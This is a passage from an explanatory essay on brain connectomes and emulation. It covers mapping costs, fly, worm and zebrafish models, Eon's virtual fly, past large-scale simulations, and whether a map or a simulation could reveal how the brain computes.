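| Imaging with 91-beam electron microscopes | 80 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years |
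| Uncompressed images | 1 exabyte | 2.4 zettabytes |
| Proofreading with 2023 methods | 100,000 person-years | 120 million person-years |

A project would need 19,000 microscopes to finish the imaging in ten years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a published estimate of about 30,000. The images would fill around 15% of the world's digital storage capacity, which one forecast put at 16 zettabytes for 2025. Proofreading at Wellcome's prices would cost between $9 trillion and $26 trillion. Schons assumes automatic proofreading and multiplies the cost of a mouse map by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion for the first human map.

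Scaling up by neuron count alone can badly underestimate the labour. A mouse has about 420 times as many neurons as the male fly's map contains, and a difficult mouse neuron also takes around 100 times as long to proofread. Human neurons could also take longer than expected, since some of their fibres run from the top of the brain to the lower part of the spinal cord. Preparing the tissue gets harder too. "Mice are not bigger flies," as Simons Foundation (2021) put it, because researchers have to work out again how to stain, cut and scan a larger brain.

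Extrapolating from another animal's cost per neuron can also overestimate the cost of mapping a human brain. About 69 billion of the 86 billion human neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, so most human neurons probably take much less work to map than a large cell in the cortex. Neurons in a sample of macaque cortex received two to five times fewer synapses than mouse neurons, and if human neurons are similar, there will be fewer connections to check than an estimate based on the mouse would predict. Methods also improve, and a budget for mapping the fly based on the worm's cost per neuron would have been too high by a factor of more than 100.

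Extending the trend in map size doesn't give a firm date either, because the result depends on where the trend starts. The largest complete map grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 166,700 in 2026, doubling about every 4.4 years. At that rate, a mouse map would be complete around 2064 and a human map around 2109. If the trend starts instead with the 25,000-neuron map of half a fly brain that Google and its partners released in 2020, the doubling time is 2.2 years and the dates become 2045 and 2068. Wellcome's goal for the mouse was 10 to 15 years from 2023, earlier than either trend implies.

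Kurzweil's plan may not require a complete map of the human brain. If the cortex repeats the same patterns of wiring, as he and Byrnes expect, a few carefully proofread blocks of it could be enough to find those patterns. The hypothalamus and brainstem, with their thousands of cell types, would need much more complete maps. Copying a particular person's brain would require a complete map of that brain.

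### What a connectome leaves out

A standard connectome doesn't record how strong the synapses are. In the three-neuron example, A makes four times as many synapses onto B as onto C, but its effect on B isn't necessarily four times as great. The strength of a synapse depends partly on its receptors, the molecules that detect the neurotransmitter, and electron microscopes don't show which receptors are there.

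The counts also don't show which neurons are inhibitory. If A and B are both excitatory, A excites C directly and again through B. If B is inhibitory, A still excites C through three synapses but also causes B to suppress C through seven. The matrix is the same in both cases. Mappers can partly fix this by identifying neurotransmitters, and software has assigned a main one to most neurons in the female fly's brain.

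Some signals don't travel through synapses. Neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can affect cells some distance away. The brain has no special mechanism for clearing them, so they can act for much longer than ordinary neurotransmitters. The brain may use hundreds of kinds, and worms that lack particular neuropeptides have many behavioural defects. Hormones also reach the brain from the rest of the body. Some neurons pass electrical current directly through junctions about two nanometres wide, which are too small to see at the resolution mappers normally use.

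Neurons also differ in how they respond to the same input, largely because of their ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the membrane. Two cells with the same shape and the same synapses could fire at different rates if their channels differed. Anyone building a working model from a connectome has to measure these properties separately or guess them. Expansion microscopy could supply some of this information, but it has labelled only about 20 proteins at a time, and nobody knows how many a model would need.

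For Kurzweil's argument, the most important thing a connectome leaves out is change over time. Synapses can change within minutes, and whole branches of a neuron can grow or shrink over days or weeks. A connectome records the wiring at the moment the animal died, which includes the results of what it had learned but not the rule by which it learned. Researchers have mapped worms at five stages of development, using a different worm for each map. These maps can be compared because the wiring is much the same from one worm to the next. In mice the wiring varies with experience, so a difference between two maps could come from a particular lesson or from anything else in the animals' lives. Mapping destroys the brain, so nobody can map the same mouse before and after it learns something.

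## From a wiring diagram to a working simulation

To turn a connectome into a running simulation, a modeller has to add equations for how neurons respond to one another and find values for everything the wiring map leaves out, such as how easily each neuron fires. Researchers have done this for a fly's whole brain. Their results give a first idea of how much behaviour the wiring can explain before the missing details matter.

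### Two ways to model a neuron

Most simulations built from connectomes use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which reduces the whole cell to a single voltage. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and between signals it leaks back towards a resting value. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the fly's brain with two equations for each neuron:

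dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Here v is the voltage in millivolts (mV), v₀ is its resting value of −52, g is the input acting on the neuron, and t is time in milliseconds. The 20 sets how slowly the voltage responds and leaks, and the 5 sets how quickly the input fades. When another neuron spikes, the program adds w to g. The size of w is the number of synapses between the two neurons times 0.275 mV, and w is negative if the sending neuron is inhibitory. The receiving neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 mV.

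Suppose a neuron at rest receives a spike from an excitatory neuron that makes 40 synapses onto it. Then w is 40 × 0.275, or 11 mV, and g jumps from 0 to 11. If the simulation runs in one-millisecond steps, the voltage rises in the first step by 11/20, or 0.55 mV, to −51.45 mV, while g loses a fifth of its value and falls to 8.8. In the second step the voltage rises by only (8.8 − 0.55)/20, or about 0.41 mV, because the input is weaker and the leak has begun. The voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds after the spike, roughly 1.7 mV above rest, and then falls back. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so four such neurons spiking together would not quite make the cell fire, but five would.

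The Hodgkin–Huxley model instead calculates the currents that charged particles carry through the cell's membrane:

C dV/dt = I − G_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − G_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − G_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge and I is the input current. The other three terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each G is a current's maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels' gates have opened, and each has its own equation. Together, these equations produce spikes without a separate rule for spiking. A rise in voltage opens sodium channels, which raises the voltage further until those channels close and the potassium current lowers it again.

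The most detailed models also divide a neuron's branches into compartments, each with its own channels. They can capture effects the simple model misses, such as a branch that responds only when several neighbouring synapses are active together. But they need far more measurements. Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that a mechanical simulation of a neuron would require the full shape of its branches and the concentration of dozens of kinds of ion channel. An electron-microscope map shows the shape but not the channels, so a modeller using the detailed equations has to guess most of the numbers in them.

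### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues avoided most of the guessing by giving every neuron the same properties. They modelled 127,400 neurons from the female fly's map and took the resting voltage, threshold and time constants from earlier fly studies. They classed each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory based on the neurotransmitter that software had assigned to it. They adjusted only one number, the 0.275 mV per synapse, choosing it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the mouthpart a fly extends to eat.

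They tuned the constant on this response, so sugar activating MN9 in the model is weak evidence by itself. A control provides stronger evidence. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the correct wiring.

They also tested the model on living flies whose neurons they could switch on with light. They chose 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region and used the model to predict which would make the fly lift its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, four made the fly lift its proboscis. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. But because only 14 types moved the proboscis, always predicting no movement would have scored 87%.

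Other predictions were harder to get right by luck. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often in response to weak sugar water. The model also predicted that strong sugar would overcome the effect of the Ir94e neurons but not that of bitter-sensing neurons, and the real flies behaved that way too.

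The simulation also predicted a result that would be easy to miss from the connectome alone. It predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would not strongly activate a neuron that triggers grooming, even though the group makes 78 synapses onto it. Recordings from flies matched this prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons that receive the same signal cancel most of its effect.

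The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions the team could check, or 84% without the screen of 106 types. Raising or lowering the constant by 30% reduced overall accuracy only to between 85% and 88%. The assumption about glutamate, a neurotransmitter that can excite or inhibit in flies, mattered more. The team treated it as always inhibitory. When they treated it as excitatory instead, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

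Some of the failures have clear causes. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so an inhibitory neuron acting alone has nothing to suppress. In a real fly, it might silence a second inhibitory neuron and so free a third neuron to fire. This is the team's explanation for why the model got one cell type wrong. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the model. The team suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, and blocking a gene needed to process them reduced feeding in the same way as silencing Usnea.

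These results are good evidence that wiring largely determines how a few short paths from sense organ to muscle work. The team expected the model's firing rates to be wrong and relied only on broad comparisons between conditions. Experimenters also already understood the feeding and grooming reflexes well, which is why they could check so many predictions.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu leads engineering, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats. In its announcement, quoted by Human Progress, Eon described this as "closing the loop from perception to action" in a whole-brain emulation, and said the earlier brain model was 95% accurate. That figure matches the result for the screen of 106 cell types, but accuracy across all predictions was 91%.

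Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account, in which the fly combines brain and body models that others had mostly published already. The brain model is Shiu's, and the body is a physical simulation with 87 joints that another group built from an X-ray scan of a fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a few of its output neurons and moves the body accordingly.

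When the fly touches sugar, for example, the program activates its taste neurons. The signal spreads through the connectome to MN9, and the program makes the fly feed when MN9 is active. Virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae and, through them, the neurons that command grooming. Two other types of output neuron steer the fly, and another sets its forward speed. The connectome therefore helps determine what the fly does next.

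The brain model sends commands for speed and direction and leaves the leg movements to separate control software, which was trained to imitate the walking of real flies. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. Eon's staff also chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands down from the brain, and Eon used a handful. The simulated eyes also send signals to the brain model, but the company calls this activity "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour.

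In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues showed why a realistic walk is poor evidence for a realistic brain. They connected a worm's 302-neuron connectome to a simulated fly's body. Signals from 148 sensors on the body went to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections, and a trained network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for six legs. The simulated body walked much like a real fly, although worms have no legs. They think a randomly wired network would have worked equally well in place of the connectome, because all the learning took place in the network that produced the leg commands.

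The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga made a similar point about Eon's fly in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Because Eon had not published how it joined the brain to the body, he could not tell whether the model was any more accurate than a random network. Shiu largely accepted the criticism and told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy". The obvious test is to repeat Shiu's control with the body attached. If a fly with shuffled wiring still found its food and stopped to groom at the right moments, the connectome would be contributing nothing to those behaviors.

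Eon's fly may not meet a definition of brain emulation that Shiu helped to write. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires even a minimal emulation to represent the diversity of cell types, but Shiu's model distinguishes only excitatory from inhibitory neurons.

After the release of the male fly's map in September 2026, people posted more videos of fly brains, now playing *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, controlling robots and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked for the code, and most of the demonstrations whose code he found did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The *Beat Saber* clip's creator said the system had been overtrained on one piece of music, made little use of visual input and failed on other tracks. Other projects added a flexible trained program to the connectome, and that program could have done the task alone.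 Mineault welcomed the public interest but considers a complete loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem. The male map should make the problem easier because it includes the nerve cord.

### Predicting activity from wiring

Behaviour is a loose test, since many different brains could produce the same movement. A stricter test compares the activity of individual neurons in a model with that of the same neurons in an animal.

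The worm *C. elegans* is the obvious animal to try this with, because biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate the neurons in the worm's head one at a time, while a microscope recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 6% of the measured pairs, the second neuron responded reliably to the first.

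They then built a model from the connectome and simulated the same experiment. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than others, but the model scored below 0 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average response for every pair. Next, they used a computer to find the strengths and signs of the wired connections that best fitted the recordings. The match improved but was still poor.

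Part of the explanation is signalling that bypasses the wiring. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. Neural activity in these worms matched the wiring diagram better than it did in ordinary worms, though still not well. Some of the neuropeptide signals took effect in less than a second, so a modeller can't treat them all as slow changes in the worm's general state. Biologists are starting to map this second network. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines data on gene activity with tests of which neuropeptides act on which receptors, and its draft map is densely connected.

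The worm result is compatible with Shiu's. Shiu mainly tested whether one neuron would activate another at all, in circuits with strong, direct wiring, while Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response across the whole head. Most worm neurons also do not spike, and a pair of them could respond differently from trial to trial, so no model with fixed properties could have matched the recordings exactly. But the worm has the oldest and best-studied connectome, so its example is a reason to doubt that a map of a larger brain will be enough to explain how that brain works.

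A model can do much better if its builders know what the circuit is for. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024). Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, all taken from the wiring diagram. They left 734 numbers to be learned, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds and how strong one synapse is between each pair of types. They then trained the network on video clips to detect which way things were moving, adjusting only those numbers and using no recordings of fly brain activity.

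They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten versions correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 types where experimenters knew the answer, and identified the two families of neurons that first detect the direction of motion. With the correct wiring but random values for the free parameters, the network still predicted light and dark preferences well but failed to predict which cells detect direction. Training without the detailed wiring also gave poor predictions.

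Even so, the wiring and the task did not determine how every neuron would respond. One type of neuron responds to upward motion in real flies, but in the 50 trained networks it responded to upward motion in some, downward motion in others and neither in the rest. The networks that matched real flies had the lowest average error on the task, but only by a tiny margin, 5.297 against 5.316 for those that responded to downward motion. Without recordings from flies, a researcher would have had little reason to prefer one over the other.

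Wiring can also help predict neural activity in vertebrates. Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior*, mapped nearly 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of a larval zebrafish, in a region that helps to hold the eyes still. When the brain sends a brief signal to move the eyes, this circuit turns it into a lasting signal that keeps them in their new position. A sorting program found two groups of neurons in the seemingly disorganised wiring, one for eye movements and one for body movements. Vishwanathan and colleagues then put the wiring into a network model with a few constraints from physiology, and the model's activity was statistically consistent with recordings. The model matched the population as a whole, which is a weaker result than predicting each neuron's activity, but it did not require training on a task.

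Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used artificial networks to study the general problem. One network, the teacher, stands for a brain. A second, the student, has the same connections, but its neurons and synapses have different properties, and it learns to reproduce the teacher's activity. They found that the same connectome often allows many different patterns of activity, even among networks that perform the same task.

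A three-neuron circuit shows how this can happen. Suppose A excites both B and C, and B inhibits C. If B has a high threshold, it stays silent when A fires, and C responds. If B has a low threshold, it fires and silences C. The wiring is the same in both cases, but a brief recording from B would show whether its threshold is high or low. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found something similar in their larger networks, where recordings from a small subset of neurons could be enough to predict the activity of the rest. Their theory can also help experimenters choose which neurons to record. This is encouraging for work on large brains, where nobody can record every neuron, although real neurons may differ from one another in more ways than artificial ones do.

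### Size without fidelity

The best-known brain simulations began before anyone had a suitable connectome. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build models of rodent cortex with detailed ion channels. In 2009 he told an audience that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. His team's main result, published in 2015, was a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had recorded from and traced only a small sample of real neurons, so it filled the model with copies of them and used rules to decide where their branches connected. The model reproduced several activity patterns that experimenters had seen in living tissue.

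The European Union chose Markram's larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, as one of its flagship research programmes in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists criticised its management and narrow aims in an open letter. Many of them thought it was too early to simulate the whole brain when so little was known about its parts. The project changed its leadership, spread its money more widely and ended in 2023 after spending around €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases, shared computing services and experimental chips modelled on neurons, but no working simulation of a human brain.

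Kurzweil wanted researchers to understand each brain region before they modelled it, so his supporters can fairly say that the project did not follow his plan. It is better evidence against the hope that principles will emerge from putting enough biological detail into a large enough computer, though it does not rule that out, because most of the detail was missing.

More powerful computers have since made much larger simulations possible. In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulated neurons had several compartments and realistic ion channels, and each simulated second took about half a minute to compute. But no complete map of a mouse cortex exists, so the team used statistical rules to set the connections instead of copying them from a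 particular mouse.

Simulations with simpler neurons had reached human scale by 2005, when Eugene Izhikevich simulated a hundred billion neurons. His simulation had to regenerate its wiring at every step and took 50 days to simulate one second. Clusters of graphics chips now run simulations nearly as large, and much faster. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such runs as feasibility tests. The runs show that a computer can handle that many neurons and synapses, and they would show much the same with random wiring.

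Neuron counts are therefore a poor measure of progress towards emulation. Shiu's fly model has about a millionth as many neurons as Izhikevich's simulation, but it made correct predictions about a real animal. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models on ten aspects of realism and found some that no model included.

### Why fixed synapses cannot learn

Most simulations leave out plasticity. In Shiu's model, the strength of each connection, w, never changes. The input to a neuron fades within a few milliseconds of the last spike, and the voltage leaks back to rest soon afterwards, so almost nothing remains a tenth of a second later. Because the model's neurons are silent at rest, the whole brain then returns to its starting state, and a second taste of sugar affects it just as the first did. A real fly can learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock, but repeating the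 same pairing would have no lasting effect on this model.

A circuit with fixed synapses can still hold a short-term memory. Neurons that excite one another in a loop can keep a signal going, as the zebrafish circuit does when it holds the eyes in place. The memory lasts only as long as the activity, so the circuit can't store a skill or a fact this way until next week.

To learn, the model would need a rule that changes w. In many synapses, neuroscientists have observed a version of Hebb's rule that depends on timing. The connection grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker when the order is reversed. In the earlier example, four neurons, each with a w of 11 mV, just failed to make a fifth one fire. Suppose that each w grows by 0.1 mV each time the four fire just before the fifth. After ten times, each w reaches 12 mV, and the four neurons can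 make the fifth one fire by themselves.

It is hard to know which learning rule to write. Rules differ between types of synapse, and many depend on chemical signals that indicate whether something good or bad has happened. Dopamine neurons carry such signals in flies, but Shiu's model treats them as ordinary excitatory neurons, so a signal that would make a fly learn only raises the voltage of other neurons in the model. Mistakes in a learning rule also build up. A synapse that starts 10% too strong stays that way if its strength can't change, but a faulty rule changes the network again with every experience.

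The review *Connectomes* calls a simulation of this kind "a twin of the wiring", run in a single state, rather than a twin of the living brain. Such a simulation may be good enough for studying reflexes, but its synapses are fixed, so it doesn't contain the learning algorithm. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to get AI from the brain, because that algorithm is the part Byrnes and others most want.

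### The shortage of data

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data limits brain emulation more fundamentally than a lack of hardware. A single graphics chip can simulate an insect's entire nervous system, and Shiu's model took about five minutes on one processor thread to simulate each second of fly time. A simplified mouse brain would need one or two terabytes of memory, which four to seven of the largest current chips could hold. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but nobody has the mouse connectome this would require.

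Besides a connectome, modellers need recordings of neural activity, to set the values that the connectome leaves open and to check the simulation's results. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best efforts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons. These recordings usually track calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, and take between one and 30 images a second, so they miss individual spikes. They last minutes or hours, and the animal generally has to keep its head still. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain.

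Recordings are most useful when they come from the same animal as the map, but it is extremely rare to have both from one animal. Even then, passive recording may not be enough. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. To find out, experimenters have to activate neurons one at a time, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm.

Better algorithms can make up for some of the missing measurements. Lappalainen and colleagues got good predictions without recordings by training a model on a task, and software that fits large models to data has improved greatly. But training on a task requires knowing what the task is, and nobody knows that for most of the human brain. And where several settings fit the available data equally well, better fitting software will only find more such settings.

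Zanichelli and colleagues work in this field and would benefit if funders paid for more data, and they disclose that Shiu owns shares in Eon. The report's conclusion nevertheless agrees with the experiments. The worm model failed even though it had a complete wiring diagram and very few neurons, so a faster computer would not have made it work.

They propose to start with worms, fish and flies, where researchers could map the wiring, label the molecules and record the activity in the same animal. They hope to use these data to learn how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, and then apply the result to mammals, whose brains are too large to record in full. The plan depends on this relationship carrying over from flies to mice. Their neurons differ so much that researchers may have to work out much of it again in mammals, where the data are hardest to get.

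## Whether a map or a simulation reveals how the brain computes

Suppose researchers overcame the shortage of data and had a perfect map of a human brain, or an emulation that behaved exactly like the original. Kurzweil expects such tools to expose the brain's principles of operation. Sceptics think researchers could have both and still not know what algorithm the brain runs. Their argument has four premises:

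1. A map or an emulation describes the brain at Marr's physical level, as parts and the connections between them.
2. Getting from there to the algorithm takes methods of analysis, and the usual methods of neuroscience fail even on simple machines that people fully understand.
3. An adult brain owes much of what it does to learning, and the result of learning may be too intricate for anyone to describe briefly.
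4. Neither problem comes from a lack of data, so perfect data would not solve it.

### A chip with a perfect map

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience's methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Atari's early games console. Another team had already stripped the casing off some of these chips with acid, photographed them and traced how all 3,510 transistors connect. From this map, that team built a simulator that calculates the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to run the opening seconds of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated a transistor switching on as a neuron's spike.

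Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, the small stores that hold the values in use. It then reads the next instruction. They wanted to know whether seven common kinds of analysis would lead towards this explanation.

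| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several types, in repeating layouts | The chip has only one physical type, and the sorting did not show how the groups work together |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors that every game needed, and 186 that only one game needed | Transistors do simple jobs such as adding, and none is specific to a game |
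| Comparing a transistor's activity with the picture on screen | Some transistors that responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Measuring which transistors switch on together | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination across the group | Brains show the same pattern, so it says little about the chip's design |
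| Averaging the activity in each area | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one area's past activity predicts another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | It also reported a false link and overlooked a real one |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Knowing that these signals exist does not explain what the chip does with them |

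Many of these results look like published findings about brains. A researcher who didn't know how computers work could have reported that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*. More data would not have corrected the mistake, since Jonas and Kording already had complete data. The map was needed to build the simulator, and the simulator ran the games, but neither explained the cycle of reading and carrying out instructions.

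### Whether the chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains. Brains are analogue and noisy, and they do far more in parallel. A typical neuron has orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. The brain also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. But several of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. It is small and free of randomness, and experimenters can change any part of it.

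The test is also less fair because the chip follows whatever program is in its memory, so no transistor could have specialised in *Donkey Kong*. A brain stores its skills in its synapses, which lets parts of it specialise, and damage to the visual cortex does cause blindness. Researchers should therefore learn more from disabling parts of a brain than parts of a processor. Jonas and Kording, however, suspect that neuroscientists overestimate how neatly the brain divides into modules, because even neighbouring cells in the visual cortex respond in very different ways.

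The choice of behaviour also made the effect of disabling one transistor hard to interpret, because starting a video game takes several kinds of operation. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that require only one kind of processing, though they seldom fully succeed. Jonas and Kording agree that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They add that if they had known processors contain adders, they could have searched for one.

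That makes the study strong evidence against the hope that principles will emerge from data alone. It is much less relevant to researchers who start with a theory and use the data to test it.

### Prediction without explanation

An accurate simulation can also leave the algorithm unknown. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) discusses a neural network trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The network predicts how neurons will respond to new kinds of images, even in animals it was not trained on, and its internal values carry information about the neurons' types and connections. But this has not revealed how the cortex computes. Serre and Pavlick compare such models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the motions of the planets well but was wrong about what moves them. They also describe networks trained on artificial orbits that obeyed Newton's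 laws. These networks predicted the orbits accurately but failed at related physics tasks, so they had apparently not learned the laws.

A model like this is only a simulation. An emulation would be more useful, because an experimenter could change a part and trust the result. Jonas and Kording could already do this with any part of the 6502, though, because their simulation was in effect an emulation of the chip.

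### Networks without a short description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that learning produces something too intricate to describe. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. Training then sets millions of weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. Engineers understand the code and can inspect every weight, but they can't explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

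Lillicrap and Kording explain this through compression. Three rules are enough to never lose at noughts and crosses. Nobody knows how many rules perfect play would take in the board game Go, and a player who has learned any small set of them can still improve a great deal by learning more. Books on Go therefore help people play better but don't give them a method for playing perfectly. A network that plays Go well has to contain much of the detail that a small set of rules leaves out.

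Everyday knowledge also can't be derived from a general principle. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and may know a lot about each, so any complete account of how a brain recognises things would have to be very long. According to Lillicrap and Kording, researchers can instead hope to describe briefly how the network acquired this knowledge, by stating its architecture, learning rule and training goal. They can't summarise the data it learned from, but they can say where the data came from.

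Some neuroscientists hope for a description in between, like the one physicists have for gases. Temperature and pressure predict what a gas will do, even though nobody can list the position of every molecule. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works because gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each neuron may be unique, and its connections can reflect events from the animal's whole life.

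They present this as a conjecture, and it doesn't apply equally to every ability. A brain might use a short procedure to draw on a huge store of incompressible facts. Trained networks do sometimes find short procedures. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to solve new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls as this happens. In one well-studied case, researchers found that a network does clock-like arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round, by turning the numbers into waves. Recognising balloons probably has no solution as compact as this one. Human reasoning may lie somewhere in between, since it applies general methods of inference to many particular facts.

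### Reading a language model's weights

In the interview with Adam Marblestone, Patel raised the same problem for brain mapping. Researchers with access to a language model can read all its weights, and they have identified a few simple circuits this way, including ones that continue a repeated pattern, but they still can't explain why the model is intelligent. The brain has no such table of numbers, and a map of it would be harder to read, so Patel asked why one would explain human intelligence.

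Researchers have more to work with in a language model than they would in a connectome. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that they can also measure the model's training history, and can repeat the training or alter it. Even so, the paper describes the study of these models' inner workings as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework. Still, Serre and Pavlick report that researchers can make a model respond to "good" with "bad", or with the Spanish "bueno", by adding a particular pattern to its activity. This shows how the model represents certain relations between words, but it falls far short of explaining how the model writes a program.

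Marblestone disputed the premise that nobody understands language models. People know the architecture, the learning rule, the starting values and the training data, and he counts that as a description of what the model fundamentally is. He wants to describe the brain in the same terms. He said the circuit that recognises the Golden Gate Bridge will be an incredibly complicated learned pattern, and that he doesn't need to understand it. He cited Lillicrap and Kording in support.

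Patel answered that engineers know these things about language models because they built them. Nobody worked out the learning rule by looking at the weights. This is the hardest point for Marblestone to answer, because a connectome is a record of the finished weights, and an incomplete one.

It is hard to infer a learning rule from a map of a brain that has already learned. Suppose an animal sees a light before every meal until it expects food. Under Hebb's rule, the connection from "light" to "food" grows whenever both are active. Under an error-correcting rule, it grows only to the extent that the food is unexpected. Both rules end with a strong connection, so a map made at this point fits either one. Now suppose the experimenter plays a sound together with the light before each meal. Under Hebb's rule, the connection from "sound" to "food" grows too. Under the error-correcting rule, it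 hardly changes, because the light already predicts the food. A map made after this second stage could distinguish the rules, but only if researchers knew what the animal had experienced and which neurons responded to the sound.

### The connectome as a set of constraints

Marblestone told Patel that he expects a connectome to help test theories rather than produce them. Researchers already have theories to test. The cortex may learn by something like backpropagation or by another method. Each synapse may adjust itself using only local signals, or it may depend on signals broadcast from elsewhere. When the brain interprets what it sees, it may go straight to the most likely explanation or try out many. Each theory implies something about the wiring, and Marblestone thinks the connectome will provide "a huge number of additional constraints" that rule some of them out. For instance, researchers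 could use a map to check whether the brain really lacks the backward connections that backpropagation needs.

Marblestone would also use maps to settle simpler questions. Neuroscientists don't know how many kinds of dopamine signal a mammal's brain uses, or whether the front of the cortex connects to the hearing areas in the same way as to the visual areas. Answering such questions one experiment at a time is slow, and neuroscientists could answer many of them with a single map. Marblestone has a stake in this, because his organisation backs the brain-mapping nonprofit E11 Bio.

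The number of constraints matters less than whether they help distinguish between theories of how the brain computes. A map can contain millions of connections that every theory under consideration predicts equally well. The work on predicting activity from wiring also showed that the same connectome can be compatible with very different behaviour until someone records from a few of the neurons.

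The right theory may also be missing from the list. Marblestone attributes a version of this objection to György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist who studies the brain's rhythms. On Marblestone's account, Buzsáki regards the concepts of psychology and AI as human inventions, and thinks neuroscientists should find the brain's basic operations and name those.

*The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (Buzsáki, 2020) argues against organizing brain research around psychology's terms. Researchers typically choose a word such as "attention" or "imagination" and look for the part of the brain that does it, but the word may not correspond to any single mechanism. Buzsáki's own field argued for years about a slow rhythm in the hippocampus, which two researchers interpreted in nearly opposite ways. His mentor, Endre Grastyán, studied cats and linked the rhythm to noticing things, while Cornelius Vanderwolf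 studied rats and linked it to voluntary movement.

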